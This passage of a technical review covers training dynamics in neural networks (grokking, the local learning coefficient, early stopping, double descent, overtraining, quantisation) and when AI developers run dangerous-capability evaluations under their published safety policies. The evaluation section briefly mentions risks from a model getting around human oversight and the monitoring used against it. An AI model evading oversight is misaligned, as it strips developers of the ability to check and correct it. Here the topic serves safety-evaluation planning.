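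Their optimiser takes a series of small steps, each using data from one randomly chosen source, then uses the total movement in place of the usual gradient. This favours weights at which the gradients from different sources point in similar directions. The 3-billion-weight model reached nearly the same pretraining loss as with standard training, but its loss on unfamiliar data was 0.012 lower. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved by up to 15%.

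A model with a slightly worse pretraining loss can be a better starting point for fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared versions of OLMo-2-1B, an open language model, that differed only in weight decay. The validation loss was 2.609 with a decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0, but the two models with stronger decay did noticeably better after fine-tuning. Across the whole study, models with lower pretraining loss still tended to perform better downstream.

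Flatness has been a weaker predictor outside artificial text. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 and Llama models on four commercial datasets. They measured flatness by the trace of the Fisher information, which equals the Hessian trace when a model's probabilities are exactly right. Among models with the same validation loss, flatness did not reliably predict quality. Validation loss ranked models fairly well when the base model, dataset and training method were the same. This result concerns fine-tuning and doesn't contradict the experiments on saturated models, but it is evidence against choosing real models by flatness.

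These studies compare different training methods and settings. None of them tracks a single model while its loss stays flat, so they don't show that ability keeps growing during that time.

### Does a large model grok one group of texts at a time?

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for delayed generalisation within a single pretraining run. They studied ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights. Each layer of the model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

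Li and colleagues count a text as memorised from a given checkpoint if its loss is below a small threshold and stays close to its final value from then on. They drew 10,000 training texts from each of four areas (mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry) and grouped them by the checkpoint at which the model memorised them. They also grouped benchmark questions by the checkpoint from which the model always answered them correctly, and paired each group of texts with the questions most similar to it.

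In the mathematics pairs that Li and colleagues show, the loss on the texts levelled off first, and accuracy on the matching questions jumped later. The delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later. They call this local grokking because each group of data has its own timing, rather than the whole model making a single jump.

The leaps are weaker evidence than they look. If a model learns another tenth of the questions at each of ten checkpoints, its overall accuracy rises in a straight line. But if we group the questions by when the model learned them, each group still jumps abruptly from wrong to right. The delays could arise simply because answering questions about a subject is harder than predicting text about it.

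The word "memorised" is also misleading here, because a low loss on a text the model hasn't trained on is a form of generalisation. OLMoE trained on most texts only about once, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a text could settle before the model had trained on it.

The timing of the correct answers is also uncertain. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes frequent reversals in benchmark scores, even late in pretraining. Under Li and colleagues' rule, one wrong answer at a late checkpoint makes a question count as learned later. Li and colleagues also briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that this fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the pattern.

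### What the routing shows

The changes in OLMoE's routing are more informative because they occurred in texts whose loss had already settled. For each text, Li and colleagues list the experts that carry most of the routing weight in each layer, and they call this list a pathway. They measure the distance between two pathways by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. For example, if one text uses experts 3 and 1 and then 9, and another uses 3 and 4 and then 9, the distance is 1.

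Early in pretraining, most texts took nearly the same route. The routes moved apart as the model memorised individual texts, then became more alike afterwards. This convergence was strongest in the early layers, while in the last layer the routes moved further apart. The route of a single text also became smoother, meaning that successive layers used experts with more similar routing weights.

Both measures need only training texts, so they could track downstream ability without a test set. Across the four areas, pathway distance correlated with benchmark accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98, and smoothness at 0.92 to 0.99. Training and validation loss correlated more weakly with accuracy, sometimes with the wrong sign.

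However, Li and colleagues calculated these correlations only over the checkpoints at which accuracy was already rising steadily. Their rank correlations suggest that this left about four to six checkpoints per area. Over so few points, almost any two quantities that change steadily will be strongly correlated. They also prove a link between simpler routing and better generalisation, but for a simplified one-layer model. A stronger test would be to fix the measure in advance and use it to predict the scores of other models.

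So OLMoE's internal routing kept changing while its loss on particular texts was flat. But the model was still learning from other texts at the time, and the study doesn't distinguish the effects of that learning from a delayed switch to general solutions.

### Grammar appears first in familiar phrases

Muckatira and colleagues designed a test closer to the original grokking experiments, with one group of examples that the model had seen and another that it hadn't. They used BLiMP, a collection of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score about 50%.

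For each pair, they extracted the shortest phrase that contains the error and the context needed to notice it, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". They counted a pair as exposed if either phrase appeared word for word in the training text. They then measured how many training steps passed between the model reaching 80% accuracy on the exposed pairs and reaching it on the unexposed pairs. The main model had 60 million weights, and they trained it for 2,000 steps with three random seeds.

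| Grammatical rule | Example of the contrast | Lag in steps | Seeds with a significant lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | this sketch / this sketches | 100–500 | 2 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, verb changed | Paula references / Paula reference | 300–500 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, noun changed | students perform / student perform | 300–900 | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past forms | the mushroom went / the mushroom gone | 500–600 | 3 of 3 |
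| Sentences with "there" | there is soon to / there is willing to | 400–500 | 3 of 3 |

One seed is missing for the third rule because the unexposed pairs never reached 80%. To check whether the lags were due to chance, Muckatira and colleagues repeated the calculation with 1,000 random splits of the same sizes. The lags were usually too large for random splits to explain.

These five rules come from the six of BLiMP's 67 sets of sentence pairs that passed the filters. Most of the others were excluded because the model learned them too early or never learned them well enough, or because they had too few usable phrases. The filters did not require the model to learn exposed pairs first, yet five of the six sets showed a lag. This supports an effect of familiarity in the rules that could be tested, but it doesn't show how common the effect is across grammar.

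The evidence that exposure to a phrase caused the lag is weaker. Phrases in the training text probably contain more common words, which a model learns earlier anyway, and the random splits don't control for word frequency. A pair also counted as exposed if its phrase appeared at any time during the 2,000 steps, even after the model had learned the rule.

The setting also differs from grokking because the training loss did not plateau. It fell from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.91 at step 600 and 4.00 at step 2,000. Accuracy on the second rule in the table rose from 57% at step 300 to 70% at step 500 and 90% at step 2,000. These results show that a model learns a rule for familiar phrases first and extends it to others soon afterwards. This is a mild form of delayed generalisation, but it happened while the model was still learning quickly.

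The internal changes don't match the simplification seen after grokking either. Muckatira and colleagues subtracted the model's activations for each ungrammatical sentence from those for its grammatical partner. The effective rank of these differences generally rose after the model had learned a rule, whereas the effective rank of the embedding in Truong's modular-arithmetic networks fell. These results don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different parts of a network, but they show that falling rank isn't a general sign that a language model has learned something.

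*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that models with 410 million to 13 billion weights acquired a set of skills in much the same order, even across model families and training data. This pattern may explain why some abilities look delayed. If harder skills build on easier ones, they will arrive later without a separate phase of memorising.

### Measuring degeneracy

Models make internal progress during some plateaus, even when every training example is new. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) trained small transformers on tasks such as adding up numbers in a moving window. The loss stayed high for a long time and then dropped suddenly, but the model's attention had been shifting gradually towards the right positions before the drop. Researchers had to know which positions were right to see this shift. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is an attempt to detect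 internal changes without such knowledge.

The LLC measures how degenerate the loss surface is, meaning how freely the weights can move without raising the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

where λ is the LLC. A lower value means a more degenerate surface, in which a larger share of nearby settings remains almost as good as the best one.

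In a network with one weight x and loss x², x can vary over a width of 0.02 while the loss stays within a tolerance of 0.0001. If the loss is x⁴ instead, the width is 0.2. Making the tolerance 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first width by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of only 10. The LLC is therefore ½ for x² and ¼ for x⁴. It would be 0 for a weight that had no effect on the loss.

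The LLC differs from sharpness. The loss 100x² curves 100 times as steeply as x², but both have an LLC of ½. The second derivative at the minimum is zero for both x⁴ and a flat line, so the Hessian can't be used to tell them apart.

Researchers can't compute this volume directly for a large network, so they start from a checkpoint and take many small gradient steps with added noise, while a weak pull keeps the weights close to where they started. The less the loss rises on average, the lower the estimate of the local learning coefficient. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) found that this method was accurate on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the correct value is known from theory. With suitably chosen steps, the estimate also stayed the same when they rescaled the layers without changing the network's output. The best-known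 objection to sharpness is that it can change under such rescaling.

No one knows the true values of the local learning coefficient for transformers. The coefficient is also defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training usually isn't at one. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) therefore relies more on how the estimates rank than on their exact values.

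### Stages that the loss curve hides

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the LLC in a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They divided training into stages at the points where the LLC briefly stopped changing, then looked for changes in what the model did.

| Stage | Training steps | Main change found |
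|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common longer sequences and uses word position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads start to look at the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form |
| LM5 | after 17,000 | None identified |

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps the model repeat what followed it. Once these heads had formed, the model could complete an unusual surname after seeing it once in the same text. The heads that became induction heads had started to work together during LM2, before this was visible in their attention patterns or the model's output.

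The language model's loss curve doesn't clearly show where these stages begin and end. The method split the last stage further in three other runs out of five, but the first four stages appeared in every run.

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. They found four stage boundaries, at about 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000 steps, but only the first two were clear in the loss. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace together revealed only one of the four.

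Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, this model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse at learning from prompts containing unusually large numbers. Many weights in its final normalisation layer also shrank to zero, which may explain why the LLC fell. As with the fading of in-context learning in small transformers, the network lost an ability that its ordinary loss didn't measure.

The stages are evidence that changes in degeneracy often accompany changes in ability, but they don't show that one causes the other. The stage boundaries also depend on choices such as how much to smooth the curve and whether to measure time on a logarithmic scale. Both models are tiny, and the language model lacks the feedforward layers that full-sized transformers have between attention layers.

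Researchers know the least about the language model's last stage, which is the most relevant to what happens late in training. Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC separately for individual attention heads. The heads' curves were similar at first, then diverged according to what each head did. Two induction heads ended with almost the same overall LLC, but one had a much higher LLC on program code, and removing that head mainly hurt the prediction of punctuation and other structural patterns.

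Wang and colleagues also measured the LLC on text with only simple word patterns, generated by a one-layer model. This value began to fall for second-layer heads during LM5, which suggests that their role was still changing. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) still lists the main changes in LM5 as undetermined. Hoogland and colleagues saw further divisions within LM5 but drew no conclusions from them, because their estimates become noisier late in training.

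## When should training stop?

The best time to stop training depends on what the network is for, and a flat loss curve isn't enough to determine it. Some networks get worse on new data if training goes on too long, while others haven't started to generalise when the curve goes flat. In language models, the last part of pretraining lowers the loss but can make the model harder to fine-tune and compress.

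### Early stopping

Engineers usually use early stopping to decide when to end training. They set aside some examples as validation data, separate from the training and test data, and measure the network's loss or accuracy on them after every epoch. With a patience of ten, they stop after ten epochs in a row without a new best result, then go back to the best checkpoint. They keep the test data for the final measurement because a checkpoint chosen for its validation score tends to look better on the validation data than it really is.

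Early stopping works well when test error falls and then rises during training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains why this often happens. A network learning to tell cats from dogs tends to learn the essential features first, because they lower the training loss most. Later it picks up accidental features of the training photographs, and the validation error starts to rise.

The results also depend on which measure the engineers monitor. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared patience rules with training for a fixed number of epochs and choosing the best checkpoint afterwards, using 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets. When they could choose from the full run, choosing by the measure they cared about, such as accuracy, often worked at least as well as choosing by validation loss. Under a patience rule, using that measure instead of validation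 loss could do worse. One plausible reason is that accuracy can stay the same for many epochs while the loss is still improving, so the rule stops training too early.

### When test error falls twice

Test error can also fall, rise and then fall again during training, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues showed this in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes the setup, in which ResNet18 networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with Adam for up to 4,000 epochs, with 15% of the training labels deliberately wrong. An early-stopping rule with short patience would end such a run during the rise and miss the second fall.

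Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that longer training makes a network effectively more complex, and that test error peaks when the network is only just able to fit its training data. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) instead explains the test error curve as the sum of two U-shaped curves that reach their lowest points at different times.

A model with two coefficients shows how this works. If the model learns a coefficient at speed h from noisy data, its expected squared error at time t is

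θ²e^(−2ht) + s²(1 − e^(−ht))²,

where θ is the true value and s² is the variance that the noise adds to the fitted value. The first term is what the model hasn't learned yet, and the second is the noise it has fitted. In the table, the first coefficient has θ² = 1, s² = 1 and h = 1. The second has θ² = 2, s² = 0.2 and h = 0.01, so the model learns it a hundred times more slowly.

| Time t | Error, first coefficient | Error, second coefficient | Total |
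|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 1.97 | 2.47 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.81 | 2.80 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

Stopping at the first minimum leaves an error about twice the final one. Without noise, s² is zero and the error only falls.

Experiments on label noise are consistent with this account. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) varied the share of wrong labels from 0 to 10%, with ten random seeds per setting. With no wrong labels, test error fell throughout training at every network width. In wide networks with a few per cent of wrong labels, test error fell, rose, then fell again to its lowest point at the end of training. At 10%, it followed the same pattern, but the first minimum was lower than the second, so stopping early gave a better network. Narrow networks showed little or no double descent at any noise level.

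*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) likewise found that double descent disappeared when the labels were correct, so double descent is a weak argument against early stopping when labels are clean. Jeffares and van der Schaar add that the related effect of model size, in which test error falls twice as networks get larger, generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models.

Delayed generalisation is a bigger problem for a patience rule because it doesn't require wrong labels. A short patience would have ended the modular-addition run of Nanda and colleagues thousands of epochs too soon. But training for as long as possible is also risky, since the networks of Prakash and Martin got worse again long after they had generalised. Saving checkpoints throughout a long run and choosing among them afterwards protects against both problems, though it still misses any generalisation that would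 have come after the run ended.

### A plateau can come from the learning rate

In language-model pretraining, the loss often flattens because the learning rate is high, even though the model is still making progress. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, compare the loss surface to a valley with steep sides and a river that slopes gently downhill. At a high learning rate, the weights move down the river but also bounce between the sides, which adds to the loss and hides the progress.

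For example, let x be the distance from the river, let y be the distance travelled along it, and let the loss be

L = ½x² − 0.01y.

Suppose batch noise adds a random gradient of variance 4 across the valley. At learning rate η, each step along the river lowers the loss by 0.0001η. Bouncing across the valley raises the loss by 2η/(2 − η) on average, which is close to η. The table shows the result after 5,000 steps from a starting point on the river.

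| Learning rate | Loss removed by moving along the river | Loss added by bouncing | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 0.050 | 0.105 | +0.055 |
| 0.01 throughout | 0.005 | 0.010 | +0.005 |
| 0.1, then 0.01 for the last 500 steps | 0.045 | 0.010 | −0.035 |

The run with the high learning rate has the highest loss, although it has travelled ten times as far as the run with the low learning rate. Reducing the learning rate for the last 500 steps removes most of the bouncing and keeps nearly all of the progress.

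Wen and colleagues prove a general version of this for a straight river and small learning rates. Progress is proportional to the sum of the learning rates so far, while the added loss is proportional to the current rate. They also tested the picture on a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model. The loss dipped and rose again along the straight line between two checkpoints from a stretch at a constant learning rate, as it would between opposite sides of a valley. When they lowered the rate over the same stretch, the loss fell smoothly from the first checkpoint to the second.

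They suggest that the steep sides come from words that are hard to predict. In their artificial language, a model predicts a person's name from their city. The Hessian trace for each city is the probability that two randomly chosen residents have different names. This probability is about 0.02 if 99% of residents share one name and 0.9 if ten names are equally common. The model can therefore learn facts with one answer well at a high learning rate, but it needs a lower rate to get the probabilities right when several answers are possible.

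Many developers now use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of training, and falls quickly at the end, often over about the last 10% of steps. The older cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually throughout the run. While the rate is constant, an engineer can test whether a plateau is real by copying a checkpoint, briefly training the copy at a lower rate, and seeing how far the loss drops.

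An engineer can even continue training from the copy whose learning rate was lowered. Wen and colleagues did this with models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, returning to the high learning rate after each decay. At 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens, their single run performed about as well as separate runs with cosine schedules tuned for each length.

### Averaging checkpoints

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints can also remove most of the loss from bouncing. If one checkpoint is on the left side of the valley and another on the right, their average is near the river. In the example above, averaging ten checkpoints far enough apart to be independent would cut this loss from 0.105 to about 0.01 without changing the learning rate. But the average lies further back along the river than the latest checkpoint, and if the river bends, the average may not lie on it.

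*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) compared the two methods on a model with 160 million weights, trained on up to 100 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. Averaged checkpoints had a lower validation loss than ordinary ones, but lowering the learning rate worked better still. Averaging the public checkpoints of OLMo-1B, which has about a billion weights, gave a better model than the final checkpoint, even though the learning rate had already fallen by then.

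### Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning harder

A lower pretraining loss doesn't guarantee a better model after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints from OLMo-1B's pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. They chose the learning rate separately for each checkpoint and averaged the results over three runs.

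Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to its last checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% worse on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. Overall, it performed at the level of a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They didn't find it in models with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

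The OLMo-1B comparison is confounded because all the checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had seen more text but also had a lower rate. Springer and colleagues therefore trained models with 15 to 90 million weights from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the rate to zero at the end of every run.

Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights damaged a model's predictions more the longer it had trained. With enough noise, this damage eventually outweighed the benefit of more training. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Even when the learning rate was tuned for each 30-million-weight model, longer training before fine-tuning eventually worsened predictions of the original text in four of six tasks, and performance on the new task itself in two.

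Their theory explains this with a two-layer linear network that learns the strongest features of its data first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also increases the damage from any noise later added to the weights. If the network has d inputs and the noise on each weight has variance γ², the extra damage is 2dγ²σ. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by 1 and adds 0.5 of damage. For a feature of strength 0.3, the loss falls by only 0.09 and the extra damage is 0.15. After some point, every new feature does more harm than good if noise is later added.

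This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that models trained past convergence on artificial text became more useful. Springer and colleagues point out that pretraining on web text rarely converges. Liu and colleagues also used linear probes, which leave the weights unchanged, so sensitivity to weight changes couldn't have affected their results.

### Is the amount of text or the learning rate to blame?

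Later researchers have confirmed that heavily trained models can be fragile, but they dispute the cause. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) measured how much random noise in the weights changed a model's predictions, as a substitute for sharpness. In SmolLM3 and Apertus, open models with 3 and 8 billion weights, this sensitivity stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate fell. In SmolLM3, the loss of abilities during fine-tuning also increased suddenly at that point.

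Rofin and colleagues conclude that the falling learning rate, and not just the amount of text, drives overtraining, though they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. The final learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because it was zero in all of Springer and colleagues' small models, yet those trained on more text were still more sensitive. But the learning rate in those models probably followed a cosine decay spread over the whole run, so longer runs also spent more steps at low rates, and the effects of data and schedule are still hard to separate.

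Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the role of sharpness by changing how they pretrained models. Near a checkpoint with a small gradient, changing the weights by Δ raises the pretraining loss by about

½‖Δ‖²κ,

where κ is the curvature in the direction of the change. They trained models of 20 to 150 million weights with either AdamW or SAM, the flattening method that Zhou and colleagues tested on image classifiers. After fine-tuning on program code, the pretraining loss of a 60-million-weight model rose by 0.5 with AdamW but only by 0.1 with SAM. SAM models also forgot less than AdamW models that had started with the same pretraining loss, so SAM wasn't just acting like shorter training.

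Shortening the learning-rate decay also helped. Decaying over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but decaying over the last 5%, the shortest period tested, gave the best results after fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues then used SAM for a final 50 billion tokens on OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion. This reduced the loss of abilities during fine-tuning by 22 to 35% on three datasets, but didn't help on a fourth, about music. Springer also helped lead this study, so it isn't a fully independent replication.

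*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence on larger models. It compares schedules that lower the learning rate with one that holds it constant to the end. The table shows how the constant rate did relative to the best of the other schedules on each measure. A positive number means the constant rate did worse on loss or better on a benchmark.

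| Model | Validation loss | Score before fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion weights | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |

Models trained at a constant learning rate did worse before fine-tuning and better after it in every comparison, although the gains were small. Models whose rate had fallen also had a Hessian trace two to three times as high as those trained at a constant rate. This supports the learning-rate explanation, but Yano and colleagues compared only schedules, so they didn't test whether training on more text does harm by itself.

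An engineer who has only a heavily trained model can still limit the damage from overtraining by changing how the model is fine-tuned. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints while either moving gradually from the pretraining objective to the new one or mixing in some of the pretraining text throughout. Both methods reduced the damage. Rofin and colleagues recommend using the lowest fine-tuning learning rate at which the model still learns the new task well.

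### Robustness to quantisation

Developers often compress a finished model by quantisation, storing each weight with fewer bits. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 levels, so rounding changes every weight slightly. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found that the resulting damage grows with the amount of training data and shrinks with model size. At some point, more pretraining would make the compressed model worse.

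Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues argue that this result mostly reflects learning-rate schedules. They measured the damage from quantisation at hundreds of checkpoints of open models with up to 32 billion weights. In SmolLM3, the damage stayed roughly constant over about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then rose sharply when the rate fell. When they trained a 160-million-weight model and lowered the rate after different amounts of text, up to 100 billion tokens, the damage was similar each time.

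Training on more text may still do some harm to very small models. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues saw the damage grow slowly with training length in a 70-million-weight model, and Watts and colleagues saw it grow in a 60-million-weight model trained on up to 192 billion tokens. Both results came from warmup-stable-decay schedules, so a stretched cosine decay can't explain them.

Averaging checkpoints looks more useful after quantisation than at full precision. When the 160-million-weight model was compressed to 3 bits, the averaged checkpoints had a lower loss than all the versions with a lowered learning rate. For OLMo-2-1B, a final stage of training with SAM made the drop in benchmark performance caused by 4-bit quantisation 40% smaller.

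### Choosing by goal

The best stopping point for one goal can be a poor one for another.

| Goal | What the evidence favours | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest test loss | Long training that ends with a low learning rate. Early stopping is better when many labels are wrong. | Language models up to 8 billion weights; small image classifiers |
| Ease of fine-tuning | Little or no learning-rate decay. Less text helped in some cases. | Decay: models up to 8 billion weights. Less text: up to 1 billion, with no effect seen at 7 billion |
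| Robustness to quantisation | A high learning rate for as long as possible, or averaged checkpoints. Less text isn't clearly better. | Decay: models up to 32 billion weights. Averaging: mainly 160 million |
| Interpretable structure | Training well past the point of good test accuracy | Small networks on artificial tasks |

The evidence on interpretable structure is the weakest. It comes mainly from Truong's modular-arithmetic networks, and nobody has shown that longer pretraining makes a language model easier to interpret.

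For language models, the main trade-off is in the final learning-rate decay, which improves the pretrained model but can make it a worse starting point for further training and fine-tuning. Developers can keep the last checkpoint from before the decay for those purposes, and lower the learning rate on a copy that they plan to use as it is.

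## When should evaluations be run?

Developers should test a model at several points during training, after every change in how they train it, and again before anyone, including their own staff, starts using it. A flat training loss is a poor reason to skip a test, because other properties of the model may still be changing.

These properties also stop changing at different times. In Truong's networks, the effective rank kept falling long after test accuracy jumped. A language model's sensitivity to changes in its weights can stay flat until the learning rate drops.

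Tests of Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network at epochs 2,000, 5,000 and 9,000 would all have shown near-perfect accuracy on the training pairs and poor accuracy on new ones. The general circuit was forming throughout this period, but an evaluator might have concluded from these results that the network would never learn to add. By epoch 14,000, the network got nearly every new pair right. The restricted loss would have revealed the change earlier, but only to someone who already knew how the finished network works.

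### What should trigger a test?

| Trigger | What it catches well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of training steps | Gradual changes | Fast changes between tests |
| A multiple of the training compute so far | Slow changes in very long runs | Late changes that take little compute |
| Time since the last test | Gains from better prompts and tools, even if the weights stay the same | Rapid training within the interval |
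| A new training stage | Effects of learning-rate decay, new data or fine-tuning | Slow changes within a stage |
| A shift in an internal measure | Changes that don't yet show in behaviour, if the measure is reliable | Anything the measure doesn't track |

For the modular-addition run, getting past epoch 14,000 takes five tests, whether the model is tested every 3,000 epochs or at epoch 1,000 and every doubling after that. In the million-step run of Power and colleagues, the first schedule needs more than 330 tests and the second only 11. With doubling, however, a change just after one test can go unnoticed until the run is twice as long.

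A compute trigger is also badly suited to the end of pretraining. If the learning rate falls over the last 10% of steps, that stage adds only 11% to the compute already used, far less than the doubling that would trigger a test. Yet the decay can change how easily fine-tuning damages the model. Developers therefore need to test the model before and after the decay, and after each stage of post-training. But testing only at these points isn't enough. The modular-addition network began to generalise without any change in how it was trained, so a change of stage would never have triggered a test.

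Evaluating a single checkpoint can mislead, because benchmark scores often fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints. Testing two or three of them helps distinguish a lasting change from noise.

### What the developers' policies require

Large AI companies publish policies on when they test for dangerous abilities. An early version of OpenAI's policy called for tests at least once per doubling of effective training compute, which also counts gains from better algorithms. Its successor, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Because OpenAI can now improve its models without major new training runs, it also introduced automated tests that it can run more often.

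The framework is less clear about use inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the document, concludes that a High level of cyber ability "probably" requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. It also notes that the framework doesn't describe the capability tests in detail.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It provides for tests before deployment and says that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which permits earlier tests but sets no schedule for them. It covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight.

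OpenAI's practice became stricter in 2026. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that tests of Astra, an unreleased model, could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability. If OpenAI had tested Astra only just before release, it would have learned this too late to protect its own research systems during training.

Eleven days later, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier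 reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* included alignment tests and close monitoring among its safeguards for internal deployment.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has changed its approach too. Its first policy required tests every three months. After one round finished three days late because its teams were improving their methods, the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests (Anthropic, 2026). Rushed tests are a weakness of calendar deadlines because they can underestimate what a model can do. But a longer interval leaves more time for an untested model to change.

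The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since July. It is built around Risk Reports, which assess the risks from all the company's deployed models, with updates on individual models between reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses internal use at length. It describes a review that precedes internal deployment, and it discusses unreleased models. It also lists among its limitations that a model's abilities or tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

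Anthropic doesn't write a new Risk Report for every model. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the company decided against one because the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond the earlier Mythos Preview. Yet Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two tests related to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic gave reasons for discounting those results, but the case shows that a trigger based on overall capability can miss a model that is weaker overall but stronger at one dangerous task.

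Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, sets an alert threshold for test scores below each level of ability that it considers dangerous, so that a model should trigger the alert before it reaches that level. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks without reaching the dangerous level. In September 2025, Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

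An alert threshold works well if an ability grows gradually. If the ability grows as abruptly as test accuracy does in grokking, a model could pass both the alert threshold and the dangerous level between two evaluations.

### Can an internal measure give early warning?

An internal measure that changed before behaviour did would let evaluators test at the right moment. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* tests one in small transformers that learn modular arithmetic. Every 200 steps, it takes the activations just before the output layer for 512 training examples and measures the effective rank r of their variation, which can be at most 128. The normalised spectral entropy is

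H = ln r / ln 128.

H is 1 if the variation is equal in every direction and 0 if it all lies in one direction. In the main experiment, H fell from about 0.78 at the start of training to 0.609 when the network generalised, which corresponds to the effective rank falling from about 44 to 19.

The alarm went off when H dropped by more than 0.05 within about 1,000 steps. In all ten runs on addition modulo 97, it went off before test accuracy reached 99%, an average of 1,020 steps earlier. Measuring H requires no test data and adds less than 1% overhead to a training step.

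The lead time is short, though. The networks took 14,360 steps on average to generalise, and the warning came about 93% of the way through. Because a network counted as having generalised only once it reached 99% accuracy, accuracy may already have been rising when the warning came.

The value 0.609 can't serve as an alarm threshold, although the study's summary presents it as one. It is the average entropy at the moment of generalisation, so many runs generalise before their entropy falls that low. In a repeat with five random seeds, three networks had an entropy above 0.609 when they generalised.

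The study also fits a formula for the number of steps left:

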